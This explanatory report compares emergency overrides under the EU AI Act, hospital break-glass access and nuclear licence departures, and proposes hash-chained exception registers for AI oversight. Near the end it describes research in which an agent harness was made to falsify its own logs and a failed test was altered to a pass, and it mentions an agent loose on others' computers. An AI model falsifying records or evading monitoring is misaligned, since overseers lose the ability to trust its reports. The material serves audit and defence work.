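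- **17:10.** Her father reports her missing, and officers search the station.
- **17:40.** A witness says Mila left with a man she didn't seem to know. The police commander calls the duty judge and then the deputy, but neither answers.
- **18:00.** The commander starts a live search at all forty stations in the city, with Mila's photo as the only target. She writes down her reasons, the failed calls and an end time of midnight.
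- **18:30.** She sends the court a written request.
- **19:25.** The system raises an alert. Officers stop a girl and her uncle, realise she isn't Mila, and let them go.
- **20:50.** A second alert shows Mila boarding a northbound tram with a man. The tram leaves before officers arrive.
- **21:30.** The judge decides.

If the judge approves the search, she can limit it to the tram line and the hours before 06:00. At 22:15, the system identifies Mila at the last stop, and officers find her there. They switch the system off straight away because the search has achieved its purpose. They can use the match in their investigation of the man, but no decision with an adverse legal effect on him may rest on it alone. The witness's statement might provide the additional evidence needed for such a decision.

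Suppose the judge refuses because the police searched forty stations when every clue at 18:00 pointed to one. The police have to switch the system off and delete the 20:50 alert, even though Mila is still missing. They can keep looking for her by ordinary means or send the court a narrower request.

But the officers already know that Mila took the northbound tram. Article 5 requires them to delete the data but leaves open whether they can act on what they remember. An officer is unlikely to ignore the tram line, and few people would want her to. National law determines whether a court would accept evidence found that way, and could reduce the problem by letting the judge approve the original station and the tram line while refusing the rest.

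The commander's half-hour delay was probably fine. If she had waited until 17:00 on Sunday, she would have met the 24-hour limit but might still have broken the duty to ask without undue delay, especially if the judge was reachable from 19:00. A late request also makes a fair decision harder. Once Mila is safe, few judges will want to call the search excessive, although finding her doesn't show that the police needed forty stations. The commander's notes from 18:00 help guard against judging the search by its outcome.

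### What to delete after a refusal

The girl and her uncle may want to complain about the stop at 19:25. Their best evidence would be the alert, which contains the two pictures that the system wrongly matched, but the police have to delete it. The deletion protects everyone whose face the cameras scanned without a valid reason. It also removes the evidence of how badly the search worked, which would benefit a force that had abused its power.

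It is not entirely clear how much must be deleted after a refusal. Article 5 requires the deletion of "all the data" as well as the results. Recital 35 includes input that the system collected directly, but exempts input that the police acquired legally under other laws. Read literally, "all the data" could include the start time and the commander's name. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of Article 5, which requires the police to notify two authorities of every use and requires annual reports on how courts decided. Nobody could count the refusals for those reports if every record of them had to be deleted.

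The following table applies the more sensible reading to Mila's case.

| Item | After a refusal |
|---|---|
| Live images and face data that the system collected | Delete |
| Alerts, matched pictures and similarity scores | Delete |
| Mila's photo from her father | Can probably stay in the missing-person file |
| The station operator's ordinary recordings | Can stay for as long as other laws allow |
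| The request, the commander's reasons and the judge's decision | Can probably stay, without details of any match |
| Times, camera locations and names of the officers responsible | Can probably stay |
| Number of alerts | Unclear, since the number identifies nobody but comes from the results |
| Who deleted what, and when | Should stay |

Officers can also keep their own note of the 19:25 stop, since the stop was their action and not an output of the system. A note such as "Stopped a girl and a man after an alert, released them after four minutes" would support a complaint without storing anyone's facial image. A sealed copy of the alert, held by the court, would be better evidence, but Article 5 doesn't exempt such a copy from deletion.

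A force that a judge had just barred from searching for Mila live might still be able to run her photo through the station's ordinary recordings later that night, unless national law forbids it. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats live identification differently from *post* identification, in which police search material they already have. Under Article 26, police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person generally need authorisation, which they can request up to 48 hours after they start. Article 26 also allows searches for a specific missing person but doesn't require authorisation for them.

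Article 26 has better rules on records than Article 5. If authorisation is refused, the police must delete the personal data linked to the search. They must also document every use of the system in the police file. A similar documentation rule would make Article 5 clearer.

### Who hears about a live search

The police must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, of each live search. The notification leaves out sensitive operational data, and its timing depends on national rules. Both authorities report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the combined figures. These must include the number and outcome of court decisions on requests.

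Suppose a country reports 45 approvals and five refusals. If the police always asked in advance, the refusals prevented five searches. If all five refusals followed urgent starts, the police carried out five searches that a court then rejected. If there were only ten urgent starts that year, the court rejected half of them. The Commission could distinguish these cases by having countries report urgent starts separately.

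The count of decisions also omits any search for which the police never requested authorisation. An authority could find some of these searches by comparing the notifications it received with the court's list. If the police had told neither the court nor the authorities, the search would appear only in the system's own log.

### Systems that haven't finished their checks

A high-risk system normally needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone puts it on the market or into service. Under *Article 46*, as published by activeMind.legal, a market surveillance authority can allow a specific system into use before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets.

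The permission applies only in that country and for a limited time while the assessment continues. Article 46 sets no maximum period, but the assessment has to finish without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, even though the full assessment is not complete, so it will probably have to rely on whatever tests the developer has finished.

The authority then informs the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. If a country objects, or the Commission thinks the permission is unlawful or the system doesn't comply, the Commission consults the country and companies involved and decides whether the permission is justified. If the Commission decides it isn't, the authority has to withdraw it, whereas no outside body has a comparable veto over a US agency's waiver.

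If nobody objects in time, the permission is confirmed. This is less risky than letting an AI agent proceed when nobody answers, because one public authority has already examined the case. But the review is slow for an emergency. A ten-day flood would end before the deadline for objections.

Police and civil protection authorities may start using the system before requesting permission when there is an urgent public security reason or an imminent threat to life. They must request permission during or after its use without undue delay, but there is no 24-hour limit. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

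This rule could destroy important evidence. For example, a rescue service might use an unassessed AI system to rank 3,000 emergency calls during a flood, and a man might die after waiting six hours. If the authority later refused permission, the service would have to discard the rankings. The recording of his call and the ambulance's departure time might survive, but an inquest couldn't see whether the system had put him near the bottom of the list. Deletion makes more sense for live face recognition, where the results can expose the movements of people unconnected to the case. In the flood example, it would be better to require the service to stop using the rankings but keep them for the investigation.

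### Logs, stop buttons and a second pair of eyes

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, even in ordinary use. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different rule.

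If authorisation is refused, the input images that led to a match would have to be deleted. Developers should therefore store those images separately from the times and names, so that deleting the images doesn't damage the rest of the log.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two people with the right training and authority must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

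The word "separately" matters because a second check can catch more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose the cameras scan 40,000 people in each search and the system wrongly flags one in 10,000. That makes four false alerts per search, or 400 over 100 searches. If one officer checks them and wrongly confirms one in ten, the police act on 40 wrong matches. A second officer with the same error rate, who checks independently, would cut this to four. If she sees her colleague's answer first, anchoring could keep the number close to 40.

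Police might be able to skip the second check, though. The exception, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption has to be set in law, so an officer can't waive the check just because time is short. But a legislature could drop the check for a whole type of search, including searches that aren't urgent. A narrower law could let one officer act when a delay would endanger somebody, and require the second check straight afterwards.

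### Which rules apply now

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems but left the emergency exception in Article 5 unchanged. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5 on live identification | 2 February 2025 |
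| Article 46 on early use | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 14 and 26, for police systems and other stand-alone uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk rules for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Article 46 already applies, but it will have little effect until the requirements it relaxes also apply. The delay is more serious for live identification, because police can already use the emergency exception where national law allows it, but the Act won't require the log, the stop button or the second check until December 2027. National law or data protection law may provide some safeguards in the meantime.

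Some police systems could go without these safeguards until August 2030. The AI Act gives public authorities until then to comply if a model enters service before the December deadline and its design doesn't change significantly. The grace period also covers additional units of the same model, so a force could buy more cameras of an older type in 2028 without yet meeting the new requirements.

The delay also affects the fundamental rights assessment. Article 27, which describes the assessment, does not apply until December 2027, but Article 5 already requires it for live searches. The safer reading is that the police already need one.

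### The dispute over live searches

The European Parliament supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023 but gave it up in a three-day negotiation that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Rights groups such as Amnesty International, which had wanted the full ban, object that a live search scans everyone who passes. They also object that the police need a network of connected cameras before the first emergency, and that a government can add new purposes once the network exists.

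Police can answer that the alternative for Mila is a few officers watching forty stations, and that she may leave the city while they spend an hour looking for a judge. They can add that the urgency test is strict and that they could lose their results if they guess wrong. These arguments support letting police start first in rare cases. They don't answer the objection to the cameras, because a judge who refuses a search at 21:30 can have the scans deleted but can't take down the camera network.

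The German state of Hesse changed its police law in 2024, and in 2025 police in Frankfurt began using live face recognition around the main station. Missing people are among those whom they may search for. In Hungary, a 2025 law let police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Pride marches. Rights groups argued that this violated the AI Act. Whether it counts as live identification depends on how quickly the police compare the pictures, but identifying people for attending a banned march isn't one of the three purposes for which the Act permits live identification.

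Regulators have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action over any of the Act's prohibited practices. It also describes enforcement as scattered, because in some countries different authorities are responsible for different prohibitions. A person stopped by police after a false alert may therefore have to work out which authority to complain to, possibly after the police have deleted the alert.

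## Emergency powers in hospitals and nuclear plants

Hospitals and nuclear plants allowed people to act first and explain later long before the EU's 24-hour rule for police. If an emergency leaves no time for the usual procedure, a doctor may open a record that the computer system normally blocks, and a reactor operator may break a condition of the plant's licence. Both are permissive overrides. Some designers of AI oversight have borrowed the hospital term *break-glass* access, which comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass.

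Staff in some hospitals have used the override so often that it became routine. Reactor operators rarely need theirs, and when they use it, the regulator normally hears within an hour.

### How break-glass access works

A hospital's record system usually grants access by role, so a nurse on the heart ward can open the records of patients on that ward. Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man at 03:00, and only the clinic that treats him can open his record. The emergency doctor selects the break-glass option to override the restriction, types the reason "unconscious, need allergies and medication", and learns that the man is allergic to penicillin.

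*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) proposes a card that patients carry, with a code for clinicians to scan. The design includes a "Break Glass" option because an unconscious patient can't approve a request. The paper lists three conditions for this kind of emergency access: the clinician must give a justification, the system must log the access automatically, and somebody must review it afterwards.

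The doctor doesn't need a colleague's permission to open the patient's record in an emergency, because the patient could die before a colleague is found. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis, getting the information matters more than protecting privacy. But if an employee looks up a neighbour's diagnosis out of curiosity, that loss of privacy can't be undone.

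The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires US hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information in an emergency. The procedure doesn't have to be break-glass access, and the emergency could also be a power cut that disables the normal login. The rule also requires hospitals to record activity in their systems and review the records regularly, but it doesn't set a deadline for reviewing an emergency access.

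### When the exception becomes routine

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. It concluded that the exceptions staff used were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021) cites figures from a study of access control in Norway. About 45% of the system's users had used self-authorisation, another name for break-glass access, and they had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way. Most of them were probably caring for patients, so the figures are better evidence of badly fitting access rules than of snooping.

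Such heavy use of the override makes it impractical to review each case. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 staff with access to records, 45% of them use the override, and each does so twice a week for 46 weeks a year. A reviewer needs five minutes to compare the stated reason with the staff roster and the patient's appointments.

> Uses: 5,000 × 45% × 2 × 46 = 207,000 a year
>
> Review time: 207,000 × 5 minutes = 17,250 hours

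A reviewer who works six productive hours a day for 220 days a year has 1,320 hours, so the hospital would need 13 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time confirming that nurses had looked up their own patients. If the hospital hired only two reviewers, they would have about 46 seconds for each case. But if staff broke the glass only ten times a week across the hospital, reviewing every case would take about 43 hours a year.

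The problem also gets worse over time, because once staff realise that nobody reads their reasons, they have little incentive to write more than "patient care". A clerk who looks up his ex-wife's record can write the same thing, and his entry will look like thousands of legitimate ones. The hospital could discipline people for writing vague reasons, but this would mostly punish nurses for rules that don't fit their work.

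It makes more sense to change the normal rules. If 90% of the overrides come from nurses covering shifts on other wards, the hospital can use the roster to give each nurse access to the ward where she is working. This leaves 20,700 overrides a year, which take 1,725 hours to review, or a little more than one person's working year. The log of exceptions is useful even if it never leads to anyone being caught snooping, because it shows which rule to fix.

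A nurse normally takes medicine from an automated hospital drug cabinet after a pharmacist has checked the order, but she can override the cabinet to get it sooner. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in situations that weren't urgent. The explanations include confusion about which overrides are allowed, poor training, and queues at the cabinet.

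One proposed remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions in time, so that nurses don't need the override. Another is to ask nurses which medical condition they need the drug for. Their answers could show why they keep bypassing the pharmacist, which a count of overrides can't do.

Doctors also dismiss many of the automatic warnings that appear when they prescribe drugs. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) write in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that rising rates of dismissal have raised doubts about the warning systems. Dismissing a warning is usually an ordinary decision, not a use of emergency authority. But people who see too many unhelpful warnings can get used to dismissing the important ones too.

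### When a reactor operator may break the rules

A US nuclear plant's licence includes *technical specifications*, which limit how the plant operates. For example, they specify how long a safety pump may be out of service before the operators must shut down the reactor. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations allows a plant to depart from these specifications or other licence conditions in an emergency.

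A reporting guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives two conditions. The action must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, which includes the plant's staff. No permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection can be "immediately apparent".

The second condition requires the operator to consider the permitted options first, but it also protects her from hindsight. If investigators take three weeks to find a valve that would have solved the problem within the rules, finding it later doesn't prove that she broke the rules improperly. They have to ask what was apparent to her at the time.

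A nuclear plant may use its emergency power without the regulator's agreement when people are in danger, but not just because following a rule would be wasteful. If a temporary breach would force a shutdown that has no safety benefit, the plant needs the regulator's agreement to avoid it. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the regulator can decide not to enforce the rule in such cases.

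Emergencies don't always require a departure from the rules. The NRC guide describes a hurricane that hit a plant in southern Florida with winds of more than 140 miles per hour. The operators had shut down both reactors before it arrived. The storm damaged the fire protection system and cut the outside power supply, but the guide doesn't mention any use of section 50.54(x).

### Who can approve a departure

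Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve the departure before anyone acts. A *licensed senior operator* holds an NRC licence to direct the work of other reactor operators. The parallel rule in Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer set of reactor rules, also accepts a "generally licensed reactor operator" at some plants.

If a more senior official is available, the decision passes to that person. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the official needs neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. The NRC clarified this because an industry template had required the plant's emergency director to get a senior operator's approval. A plant may still choose to require both approvals.

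The NRC's reading makes one person clearly responsible, which helps when minutes matter. But it lets an official who knows less about the reactor overrule the operator who has been watching it. Requiring both to agree would reduce that risk but could cause deadlock. A plant could avoid most deadlocks by letting the senior operator act alone whenever the director doesn't answer immediately.

### A departure and its reports

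The following case is invented. At 02:10 on 1 March, a pipe starts to leak, the reactor shuts down, and the high-pressure water pumps fail. The remaining pumps work only at low pressure. Cooling the reactor lowers the pressure, but the technical specifications limit how fast the operators may cool it, because rapid cooling can damage the steel vessel. The shift manager, a licensed senior operator, expects the core to run short of water in two hours, but at the permitted rate the low-pressure pumps could not start for three hours.

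- **02:20.** The plant declares an emergency.
- **02:30.** The shift manager finds no permitted way to add water in time and approves faster cooling.
- **02:50.** The emergency director arrives and takes over the decision. He continues the faster cooling.
- **03:20.** The plant must have notified the NRC by now.
- **04:00.** The low-pressure pumps start.
- **30 April.** The written report is due.

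As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the one-hour deadline. In this case, the hour runs from the declaration of the emergency. If the plant hadn't declared an emergency, the hour would have run from the start of the faster cooling.

The first call may give the regulator little information, so plant staff must keep reporting during the event. They must immediately report any worsening of conditions, how well their protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour they don't understand. They must also keep the line open if the NRC asks. Requiring a complete explanation in the first hour would probably produce worse information, because staff would have to guess.

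The full explanation comes in a *licensee event report*, due within 60 days of the plant discovering the event. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires the report to be clear enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants, but not this one, to understand what happened. The report must cover the event's timing, causes and safety consequences, and the plans to prevent similar events. It must also mention any similar earlier events at the plant that the company knows about, and name someone who can answer questions.

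Under an equivalent requirement, NASA's report on the sixth waiver would have included the five earlier ones. But the nuclear rule doesn't specifically require the name of the person who approved the departure, or a list of the permitted actions she considered. The invented report could therefore include a detailed description of the leak but little about the choice made at 02:30.

Both reporting rules also mention only departures from the technical specifications, although section 50.54(x) allows departures from other licence conditions as well. Other regulations or the licence itself may require a report in those cases. A company that copies the rules for AI should make sure the power to override and the duty to report cover the same departures.

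Operators don't need section 50.54(x) to shut down a reactor. If they shut down a running reactor by hand in response to a problem, the plant generally has four hours to call the NRC, instead of the one hour it has after using 50.54(x). The rules thus make it somewhat easier to halt the reactor for safety than to override a restriction, but they require a report either way.

### How the two systems compare

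| | Break-glass access to records | Departure under section 50.54(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for use | An urgent need for the record, as the hospital defines it | An immediate need to protect people, with no adequate permitted action apparent |
| Who authorises it | Usually the clinician who wants access | At least a licensed senior operator |
| How often people use it | For about half of 100,000 records in the Norwegian study | Rarely |
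| First report | An immediate log entry, which may go unread | Notice to the NRC, normally within an hour |
| Full account | Often only the reason entered at the time | A written report within 60 days |
| Who reviews it | Mostly the hospital's own staff | The NRC |

The nuclear system has the better record, but that doesn't mean hospitals should simply copy it. The US has roughly 95 operating power reactors. If each used section 50.54(x) once a year, the NRC would receive fewer than two reports a week. The hospital in the earlier example has more overrides than that every minute of the working day, if its staff use most of them in office hours.

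Even a few reports can seem burdensome to the companies that write them. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) discusses a petition to abolish immediate reports for events that don't involve a declared emergency. Of 16 public comments, 11 came from the nuclear industry and supported the petition. Abolishing all immediate reports for "non-emergency events" would remove the one-hour report on departures, which the regulations list in that category.

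The strongest reason to keep fast reporting is that someone outside the plant might still be able to help. NRC training material gives two purposes for event reports: to aid the NRC's emergency response and to let plants learn from experience. A report filed 60 days later serves only the second. For AI, the same reasoning supports an immediate call if an agent is loose on other companies' computers, but not if a manager has approved a small refund without the usual check.

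### What AI oversight can borrow

The two-part nuclear test would improve many AI override rules. In Dana's case, the duty manager would have to show that the eviction was imminent and that no other referee appeared to be available to sign before Friday. "The claimant needed the money" would cover only the first part. When there is time, someone other than the requester should also approve the override. A benefits office can usually arrange this, though hospitals often can't.

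The reporting process is harder to transfer to AI. A one-hour deadline only works if someone is available day and night to take the report and understands the system well enough to ask useful questions. The NRC has an operations centre for this, whereas California's 15-day deadline for most AI incidents doesn't require round-the-clock staff. An AI company could start with a duty officer from outside the team responsible for the system, but that officer would be less independent than a regulator.

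There may also be far too many AI overrides to write a nuclear-style report on each. The organisation in the earlier section on agents escalated 180 cases a day. Suppose managers override the normal procedure in 5% of them, which is nine a day or 3,285 a year. At 20 hours each, the reports would take 65,700 hours a year, the work of about 50 full-time employees. If only one override in a hundred can cause serious or irreversible harm, limiting full reports to those reduces the work to about 660 hours.

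Somebody then has to decide which overrides are serious, and the person who made the override will be tempted to call it minor. The organisation should decide in advance which types of action count as serious. For example, it could require a full report for any override that deletes customer data, whatever the manager thinks of the risk. Other overrides still need a log entry with a reason, and reviewers can check a sample.

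Hospitals also show why an organisation should count how often each rule is overridden. After 20 overrides of the same rule in a month, for example, the person responsible for it could be required to change it or explain in writing why it should stay. Reaching that limit shouldn't block further overrides, because later emergencies may be just as real.

The biggest difference may be that AI staff don't always know they are making an exception. According to the NRC guide, a departure under section 50.54(x) should be apparent when it happens, because operators know the limits and choose to exceed them. But OpenAI's staff apparently didn't weigh the risk when they left an internal model unmonitored.

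Nuclear plants have a separate rule for breaches that nobody noticed at the time. In one of the guide's examples, a plant sends samples from an air filter to a laboratory and learns 20 days later that the filter doesn't work well enough. The rules allowed about seven days of operation with a faulty filter. The plant has to submit a written report, even though it didn't know about the fault and acted as soon as the results arrived. Plants generally have to report a breach if it happened within the three years before its discovery.

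A plant therefore can't avoid a written report just by not invoking its emergency power. By contrast, a US agency that uses AI without a required safeguard may leave less of a record than one that asks for a waiver. AI companies should copy the nuclear reporting rule, but without one of its exemptions. A plant doesn't have to report a breach under this rule if the technical specification changed before the breach was discovered and no longer prohibits what happened. AI companies revise their safety policies often, so the same exemption could keep many old breaches out of their records.

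## Building an exception record that can be reconciled

An exception register needs entries that take only a few minutes to write but still let a stranger match each exception to an event, a person and a result. A nuclear-style report takes too long for most AI exceptions, and an entry like a hospital's "patient care" doesn't explain enough.

### An entry in two parts

Whoever makes the exception writes an *opening entry* at the time. An independent reviewer adds a *closing entry* when there is a result to report. With two separate entries, nobody can improve the original reasons after learning how the case turned out. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar compliance guidance to create the record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it after the work is finished.

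The opening entry for Dana's emergency payment might look like this:

| Field | Question that needs it | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Which event in the log does this entry explain? | Appeal 4417 |
| Time | Did the authoriser decide before the payment or afterwards? | Thursday, 16:04 |
| Path | Which checks and deadlines apply? | Permissive override |
| Rule set aside | Which rule keeps causing exceptions? | Rule 12, a referee signs before payment |
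| Reason code | What kind of problem prevented a normal decision? | Harm before a referee is available |
| Evidence seen | Was the decision reasonable, given what the authoriser knew? | Unsigned draft, eviction notice, two unanswered calls |
| Authoriser | Who can explain the decision, and did that person have the power to make it? | The duty manager, by name |
| Scope | Did the action stay within the permission? | One payment of $900 to Dana |
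| Expiry | When does the permission end, and what must happen by then? | Tuesday, 17:00, with a referee's ruling |

The reviewer then closes the entry:

| Field | Question that needs it | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | What did the normal procedure eventually decide? | A referee awarded benefits on Monday |
| Outcome | Did the exception prevent the harm, or cause any? | Dana kept her apartment |
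| Reviewer | Was the check independent? | The head of another appeals office |
| Dissent | Did anyone object, and why? | A clerk said a referee in the next county was free |
| Corrective action | What will make the next exception less likely? | A rota of on-call referees |

The final decision and the outcome need separate fields because they can conflict. If the referee had denied Dana benefits on Monday, the payment would still have saved her apartment. The dissent field should distinguish "I asked the clerk and the referee, and neither objected" from a blank, which may only mean that nobody asked.

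Each rule needs a fixed number. If one manager calls a rule "referee signature" and another calls it "sign-off", a program that counts exceptions will treat them as two rules.

The scope in an exception record has to name the exact action. In an invented example from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a user confirms something in an AI agent's chat window and the agent then emails a document to a press address. The firm's policy requires prior permission naming the recipient and the file, but its authorisation server has none. The firm can prove that somebody clicked "confirm" but not that anyone approved sending this document to the press. Sato's Decision Rationale Record, which explains an approver's reasons, would also need a link to the exact action.

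Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists five things that an emergency bypass should retain: the responsible owner, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time, and the required follow-up state. The first four match fields in the opening entry. The follow-up state is what must be true afterwards, such as "a referee has ruled on the appeal", so the expiry field needs more than a date. Jarmak argues that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay is the greater harm, but becomes optional under pressure if its exceptions leave no durable record.

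*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar format for approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance. Each entry has an owner, a rationale, a scope, any constraints, and links to supporting documents. A waiver can be limited by time or scope, so one that covers only a single system could run forever. Requiring an expiry date for every waiver would be better. The core format identifies the model, dataset and deployment, but a benefits office would have to add an identifier for the individual case.

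### Making later changes detectable

The register should be *append-only*, so people can add entries but not edit or delete them. If the duty manager typed $900 instead of $950, he would add a correction that refers to the original entry. But whoever administers the database may still be able to change entries directly, so the office also needs a way to detect changes.

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a different one. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, calculates each hash from the previous hash and the entry's number and content.

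Here is a chain of three entries, with invented four-character hashes instead of the usual 64-character ones. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use "GENESIS" as the starting value.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty manager authorises $900 for Dana | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Referee abstains in appeal 4502 | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Reviewer closes Dana's override | b204 | 59fa |

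Suppose somebody changes $900 to $1,900 in entry 1. The hash of that entry becomes 03d8, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so a program that checks the chain will report a mismatch. An administrator could hide the change by recalculating everything after it. Entry 2 would then contain 03d8, which would change its hash, and entry 3 would contain that new hash and change too. The chain would be valid again, but its final hash would be something like 44c7 instead of 59fa.

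An outsider who had written down 59fa would notice. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that people must still trust the operator if the operator also runs the append-only log. The office should therefore send the latest hash to somebody it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor or a public timestamping service. The hash doesn't reveal Dana's name or circumstances.

The outsider also needs the number of entries. If the administrator deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes biosecurity screening for AI agents, notes that without an outside count, a truncated log looks the same as a shorter one. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recalculate a log's chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this works only if they know where the chain should end.

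If the office sends a hash every midnight, an administrator has 14 hours to rewrite an entry made at 10:00, so the office should send the hash immediately for emergency overrides. An outside hash shows only that something changed. To recover the original text, the office also needs a full backup under somebody else's control.

### What an intact record cannot prove

A hash chain can be valid even when the record it protects is false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by making a *harness*, the software that runs an AI agent and records what it does, falsify its record as it wrote it. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after they were written.

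The researchers had also kept a second log outside the harness, and comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test, this method detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Records can also be incomplete without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some replies that contained several tool calls, then left both the reply and the rejection out of its record. With one model, this or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects only the events that reach it.

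Reading a record closely isn't a good substitute for a second log. In one test, three people read each record and decided by majority vote whether somebody had altered it. They identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones.

Zhao explains why no amount of checking can overcome this problem if all the records come from the people under review. Suppose staff handled every payment in March properly. If they had also made a secret payment and recorded it nowhere, the records would be identical, so an auditor who reads only those records can't tell whether they did. She can prove that a rule was broken if she finds a payment without the required permission, provided the list of permissions is complete. To show that no such payment exists, she needs an independent record in which every payment must appear, such as the bank's.

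Even an independent record has limits. Dai and colleagues used software to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the outside log of the model's messages, so the log contained the false result too. They detected the change only because another part of the log had recorded how the test program ended. Similarly, the bank can confirm that $900 left the account at 16:10, but not that Dana was facing eviction. Someone has to check the eviction notice with her landlord.

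### What the logging standards cover

Two standards on AI logging are nearly complete. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical association VDE, explains that the draft requires logging in normal operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene. Logs should include details such as error messages, failed operations, escalation and recovery steps. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, but an annex provides a sample data structure.

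The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the European standards bodies released as a draft for comment in May, has sections on choosing which events to log, and on storing and protecting the logs. Its table of contents lists the people involved in review only under remote biometric identification. Neither standard was final in late September 2026, according to Zhao. A companion draft on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

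These standards should help organisations build the event log. They are less likely to provide a complete exception register, because VDE's list of details includes user IDs but no authoriser, scope or expiry. Organisations can design those fields now and rename them later if the standards require it.

### Matching the log to the register

Suppose an appeals office handles 10,000 cases in a quarter. According to the event log, referees decided 9,640 normally and the other 360 were exceptions: 210 abstentions, 130 escalations and 20 overrides. The office counts each case under the first exception that occurred in it. The register has 352 entries, eight fewer than the log shows.

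The totals differ by eight, so it may look as though eight entries are missing. The real number of discrepancies is three times as high, which the office discovers by matching the records individually:

1. It waits until every deadline in the quarter has passed, makes fixed copies of the log and the register, and checks their hashes against the outside copies.
2. It compares the total number of cases with an independent source, in this example the hearing calendar, which also lists 10,000.
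3. It matches events to entries by case identifier and path. A program can do most of this.
4. It compares the details of each matched pair, including the time, authoriser and scope. If the register allows $900 and the log contains a payment of $9,000, the case numbers match but the payment is still unauthorised.
5. It lists everything left over on both sides and finds an explanation for each item.
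6. It adds corrections without changing the original entries, and then recalculates the totals.

In this example, 344 events have a matching entry. That leaves 16 events without an entry and 8 entries without an event.

| What is left over | Number | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions without an entry | 7 | Referees skipped the form | They add entries marked as late |
| Abstentions without an entry | 4 | Referees pressed the wrong button and signed a minute later | Count them as normal decisions |
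| Escalations without an entry | 3 | The entries have mistyped case numbers | Link them to the right entries |
| Overrides without an entry | 2 | One manager forgot, and nobody can explain the other payment | Add a late entry for the first and investigate the second |
| Entries without an event | 3 | These are the mistyped entries | Link them to the three escalations |
| Entries without an event | 2 | Managers authorised overrides but never used them | Mark them as unused |
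| Entry without an event | 1 | Somebody submitted a form twice | Mark it as a duplicate |
| Entries without an event | 2 | Referees reported abstentions while the log was down | Confirm one from emails and leave the other unresolved |

The four "wrong button" cases shouldn't automatically become normal decisions. A manager may have persuaded a referee to sign after she abstained, so somebody should ask the referee what happened.

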